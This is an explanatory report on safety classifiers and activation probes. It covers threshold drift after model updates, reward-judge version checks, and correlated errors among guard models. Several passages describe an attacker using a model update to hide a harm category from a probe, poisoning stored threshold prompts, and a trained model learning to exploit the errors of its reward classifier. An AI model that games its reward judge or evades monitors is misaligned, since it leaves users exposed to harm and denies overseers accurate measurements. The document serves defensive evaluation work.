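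All this drift was simulated, with one category at a time growing on a fixed schedule. Real drift may be slower, or several changes may overlap. The method also needs the classifier's activations, which a company usually can't get if it rents the classifier.

### When the model under a probe changes

A developer can update a chatbot without replacing a classifier that reads only text, although changes in the chatbot's answers may affect the classifier's accuracy. An update is more likely to break a probe, which reads the chatbot's activations, because it can change what those activations represent.

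In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private information degraded most, and those for requests the model should refuse were fairly stable.

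A probe can also fail when its ranking of prompts barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while the model changed. They ran 18 tests on public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the other nine, mostly updates to chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

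The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe trained on Mistral 7B's base model was applied to the chat version, yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, not how many errors it makes at a fixed threshold, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have approved both updates.

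This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while what a threshold flags depends on the scores themselves. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so it flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the order stays the same but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

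### Which repairs need no new labels?

The developer can detect most of these failures by running the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. This requires no new labels. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, across all the layers they tested, this check identified 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and it raised no false alarm in 88.6% of the other cases. A check based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the failures.

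The same prompts can then be used to set a new threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. But it doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the classifier caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

Duan proposed a different repair, which learns to convert the new model's activations into the old model's form. It needs the same prompts run through both models, but no labels. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan needed to use it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair on their first nine tests. The false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests with one version and in six with the other. A developer who uses this repair should also check the threshold.

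Resetting the threshold from live traffic is riskier. One method sets it so that the classifier flags the same share of traffic as before the update. If the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 5%, this method raises the threshold, and detection falls to between 20% and 32% of harmful prompts.

Stored prompts avoid this problem but need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. An attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

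### When a judge used as a reward changes version

When a classifier supplies the reward in training, a new version of it can change what the model learns, so developers need to check that version before the next training run. When Jev, the commercial classifier in their experiments, moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee and colleagues checked it by scoring all 4,324 of their labelled test examples again, which cost 14 cents.

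The old and new versions of the classifier agreed on 98.2–99.3% of examples, depending on the dataset. The new version confidently passed 29 harmful responses in the test set, compared with 30 for the old one, so the upgrade barely reduced these errors.

A high agreement rate alone couldn't have shown this, because those 30 misses make up only 0.7% of the test examples. The versions could have agreed on 99.3% of examples even if the new one had corrected every miss, so developers have to recheck the known misses separately.

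The team also kept its confidence threshold of 0.93, because at that threshold the new version's confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate, above the required 95%. Reapplying the original rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86, but only because of one or two examples. Keeping 0.93 seems sensible, since a lower threshold would have let more responses skip the second check without good evidence that Jev had improved.

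Offline tests can't show how a model will exploit a new judge, so Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the training experiments too. They trained Llama with the old version and Qwen with the new one. Overlooked harm fell in both cases when the reward was Jev's probability, but the study can't separate the effect of the version from that of the model. If a developer switches to a different judge altogether, the researchers recommend starting again from the choice of threshold and finishing with a new human audit.

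### Checks before release

After any update, the new classifier needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to train it or choose its threshold. Some should be old, to show whether it has lost earlier abilities, and some should be recent. A supplier's own results may be out of date. For example, OpenAI's published results for its current moderation classifier cover only datasets that were available when it was released in September 2024.

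The test should have separate limits for missed harm and false alarms, because a combined score can improve while one of them gets much worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless test messages:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 800 | 880 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| False alarms per million live messages, if 0.1% are harmful | 19,980 | 79,920 |

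The new version has higher accuracy and F1, but it would wrongly flag four times as many messages. Similarly, when Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, recall rose by an average of 6.3 points, but the false-positive rate exceeded its limit in four of five runs. The classifier met both limits only after they retrained the probes as well.

Results for each category of harm matter too. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to hide one category from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without setting off either the AUROC check or an estimate of the false-positive rate. Testing the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category, which the attacker hadn't seen, revealed the drop in detection every time.

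Testing every category takes many labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many a team needs to show with 95% confidence that a system's decisions are at least 90% correct. Applied to a classifier's flags, the calculation gives these numbers for an 80% chance of passing the test:

| Categories tested | True precision | Flagged examples needed per category |
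|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 179 |
| 50 | 95% | 450 |
| 50 | 91% | 13,407 |

The last row would require about 670,000 labels in total. A team with 50 categories may have to merge some of them or accept a lower standard for the rare ones.

Some problems will appear only after release, so the company should be able to revert quickly. It needs to keep the old classifier with its threshold and content policy and, if the classifier is a probe, the version of the model it reads. If the new classifier has already supplied rewards for training the chatbot, the company also needs a copy of the chatbot from before that training, because restoring the old classifier won't undo what the chatbot learned.

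Companies that rely on an outside service may be unable to return to an earlier classifier. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the toxicity classifier's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Users who switch to another classifier will have to choose new thresholds for it, and they won't be able to run the two side by side after that date.

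## What is the risk of using the same classifier at every stage?

Every classifier a company runs needs its own tests, thresholds and stored versions, which is a good reason to run as few as possible. A company that uses a single classifier to filter the corpus, supply the reward and screen live traffic needs only one content policy and one labelling effort. Decisions will also be consistent across the stages, whereas with separate classifiers, training might reward a chatbot for an answer that the live monitor then blocks. When reviewers find a new scam in live traffic, the examples used to train the classifier to block it also improve the next corpus filter and the next reward.

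François and colleagues report that duplicated and incompatible safety tools already add to developers' costs. Some companies reuse their classifiers. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-5's training data with its moderation service and other safety classifiers, and it offers that moderation service free to developers for screening their own applications.

Alibaba's Qwen team used one version of Qwen3Guard to supply the reward in the refusal experiment and a second version to monitor answers as a model writes them. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the monitor was trained partly on the reward version's classifications. To find where an unsafe answer turns harmful, the team had several language models complete the answer from each token onwards. They labelled a token unsafe if the reward version classified at least 85% of the completions as unsafe and a large Qwen model also classified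 the text so far as unsafe. The monitor's training labels could therefore omit harm that the reward version misses.

### What overlap does to a series of safeguards

Suppose a harmful case has to get past three safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, one case in 1,000 gets past all three. If the safeguards are copies of one classifier, 100 in 1,000 do, because the second and third copies miss the same cases as the first.

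Most real combinations fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. Their formula works equally well for two classifiers that miss the same harm:

$$\text{joint misses} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If two classifiers each miss 10%, the pair misses 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

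Lee and colleagues measured how often other classifiers missed the same harmful responses as Jev. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29. If their errors were independent, they would have about three of these responses in common, but they shared 15. By the formula above, the correlation between them is about 0.45. A company that added Llama Guard 3 as a second check would catch half of what Jev had confidently missed, rather than the nine-tenths it might expect from independent errors. Another classifier, WildGuard, shared 16 of Jev's 30 misses.

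Part of the overlap probably comes from responses that are hard for any classifier to judge, but the user receives the harmful answer either way.

A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. In the human audit, Jev had confidently passed ten responses whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the same one. But GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a weak judge in general, since it caught eight of the nine harmful responses on which Jev was unsure.

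Ten responses is a very small sample, and the two annotators never both called any of them harmful. The stronger judges may have been right about some. The comparison with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard uses more examples, so it is better evidence of a shared blind spot.

### Safeguards that only look separate

Research on other kinds of judging suggests that buying classifiers from different suppliers, or combining different designs, does less to avoid shared errors than a company might expect.

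Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, which returns only probabilities, with language models that explain their verdicts. The judges graded essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent.

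A larger panel has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in such a panel is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges provided about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would provide more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicts less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

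Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may persist as judges improve.

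None of these three studies tested moderation, but *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did. It reports that, for each of three chatbots, hundreds of harmful requests in persuasive wording got past three safeguards that look quite different: the chatbot's own tendency to refuse, a monitor that reads its activations, and Llama Guard 3.

Choosing a judge from another model family isn't a reliable remedy either. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 models to tell true claims from false ones, then compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended as much on each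 judge's accuracy as on the correlation, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

A company therefore has to measure the overlap for the pair it plans to use, on cases that people have labelled. It can't infer the overlap from ordinary benchmark scores. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard each have an F1 of 82.9% on one moderation dataset and Safety Reasoner has 82.8%, but the three could be missing the same texts or quite different ones.

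### One blind spot, followed through the cycle

Suppose a single classifier recognises open encouragement of eating disorders but gives very low harm scores to the same advice phrased as wellness coaching.

1. The company filters its corpus. The classifier removes the openly harmful forums and keeps the "wellness" ones, so the model learns their advice and their tone.
2. In reinforcement learning, someone asks how to hide not eating from their family. A refusal and a warm, coaching answer both get a low harm score, and the coaching answer gets a higher helpfulness score. Training makes it more likely.
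3. The company tests the finished model with the same classifier, which finds almost nothing wrong.
4. A real user asks a similar question, and the live monitor passes the answer.
5. The company selects flagged and borderline conversations for labelling. This one is neither, so the next classifier is trained without it.

The evidence for these links varies a good deal:

| Link | What researchers have found |
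|---|---|
| The filter keeps harmful text and the model learns from it | Rathi and Radford found that a small rise in labelling errors made a filter much less effective, but their errors were random, not concentrated in one blind spot |
| The reward increases overlooked harm | Overlooked harm rose in both Llama runs with Jev's yes/no verdict, but fell in all 11 models with Jev's probability |
| The monitor passes the same answers | This is certain with an identical classifier and threshold; in the Jev comparison, a different classifier still passed about half |
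| No example reaches the labellers | This follows from the selection rule; on Bluesky, the existing labels covered none of the 17 unsafe posts in categories that depend mostly on people |
| The next version keeps the blind spot | Jev's new version confidently passed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old one |

No experiment in this literature follows one blind spot through all five links. The cycle also isn't inevitable. The result for Jev's probability shows that training can reduce overlooked harm even when the classifier stays the same. A labeller could also see the missing example in a random sample of live traffic or a report from a worried parent.

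### Why the training classifier shouldn't grade the model

The test in step 3 is the easiest to fix. Testing with the classifier that supplied the reward repeats whatever errors the model has learned to exploit. In the earlier three-answer example, harmful answers fell from 50% to 2.8%, but the training classifier would measure a fall from 49% to 0.9%. Its estimate would be nearly right before training but only about a third of the true rate afterwards.

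How misleading the score is in practice depends on the judge. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, scores from judges of similar size but different model families were misleading to very different degrees.

*How2Everything* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It trained three models to write step-by-step instructions, then scored them with the judge used in training and two outside judges. The table shows the gains in points.

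| Model | Training judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Five of the six outside estimates are lower than the training judge's, but all are substantial. The outside judges also gave lower starting scores. As a percentage of the starting score, Gemini's gains are larger than the training judge's for all three models, so the table is only weak evidence of exaggeration, though it is fairly good evidence that the models really improved.

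The Qwen team did not use Qwen3Guard in the final safety test of its refusal experiment. However, one of the two reference judges was a large Qwen3 model, and an earlier version of that model had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. This connection didn't make the Qwen3 judge lenient, since it was stricter than WildGuard on the mixed-reward model. A company that had used only WildGuard would have seen a nearly perfect score for that model.

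### What to share and what to separate

The written content policy is the best thing for teams to share across stages. If each team wrote its own, their classifiers would apply different definitions of harm, and nobody could tell a classifier's mistake from a difference in the rules. A shared policy can also be quick to change. OpenAI says it can update the policy for Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. Teams should also share confirmed discoveries, so that the people who build the filter and the reward learn about a new scam found in live traffic.

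It is better for each stage to have its own model, training data and threshold. The stages need different thresholds anyway, because false alarms do more harm at some than at others. They may also need different models, because a classifier that does well on a test set can be a poor corpus filter, as Anthropic's CBRN experiment showed, and stages where no user is waiting can use a larger model.

Two classifiers trained on separate datasets are still likely to share mistakes if the same language model labelled both datasets. A guard model built from the company's own language model may also be worse at recognising toxicity if that language model was trained on filtered data.

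The company should keep at least one judge out of training. It shouldn't use that judge to filter the corpus, label examples or supply rewards, and should be careful about using it to choose between versions of the model, because picking the best of 20 versions by one judge's score is a mild form of optimisation against that judge.

The best model for checking the main classifier is an accurate one that errs in a different direction. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that several, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, miss harmful content much more often than they flag harmless content. Pairing two of these is probably a poor way to find misses. A stricter guard model would flag more harmless answers, but if it runs only on stored answers that the main classifier has passed, those false alarms just give labellers some extra reading.

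### The cost of separation, and the labels that remain shared

Independent judges can be expensive. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the language models cost between 16 and 325 times as much as Jev. A company can limit the cost by having the outside judge score only a sample. A judge that costs 100 times as much per item and scores 1% of the items doubles the total cost of classification. Paying for a panel is harder to justify. *OSReward* (2026), which studied judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that a vote among the top three judges gained about one percentage point over the best one, at several times the cost.

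Using separate classifiers can also increase false alarms. If two live classifiers each flag 1% of harmless messages, and the system blocks whatever either one flags, it blocks 1% of harmless messages when their errors coincide and almost 2% when their errors are independent. Classifiers with independent errors catch more harm together, but the added false alarms are another reason to use the second classifier for offline checks and leave live blocking to the main one.

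A more basic objection is that different classifiers still depend on human judgement. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' correct judgements, and the Qwen team used a small set of human labels to guide its automatic ones. If the experts all consider the wellness advice harmless, every classifier trained on their labels may do the same. People are also inconsistent, as the low agreement between annotators in the Jev audit shows.

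No set of classifiers is fully independent, but using different ones at different stages still has some value. Scattered human errors partly cancel out when several people label each case. In Kohli's study, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5.

More labellers won't help if the content policy leaves something out, because they will all apply the same incomplete rule. To find such gaps, a company needs people who didn't write the policy to read some of the content it allows. For the wellness forums, these readers might be clinicians who treat eating disorders.
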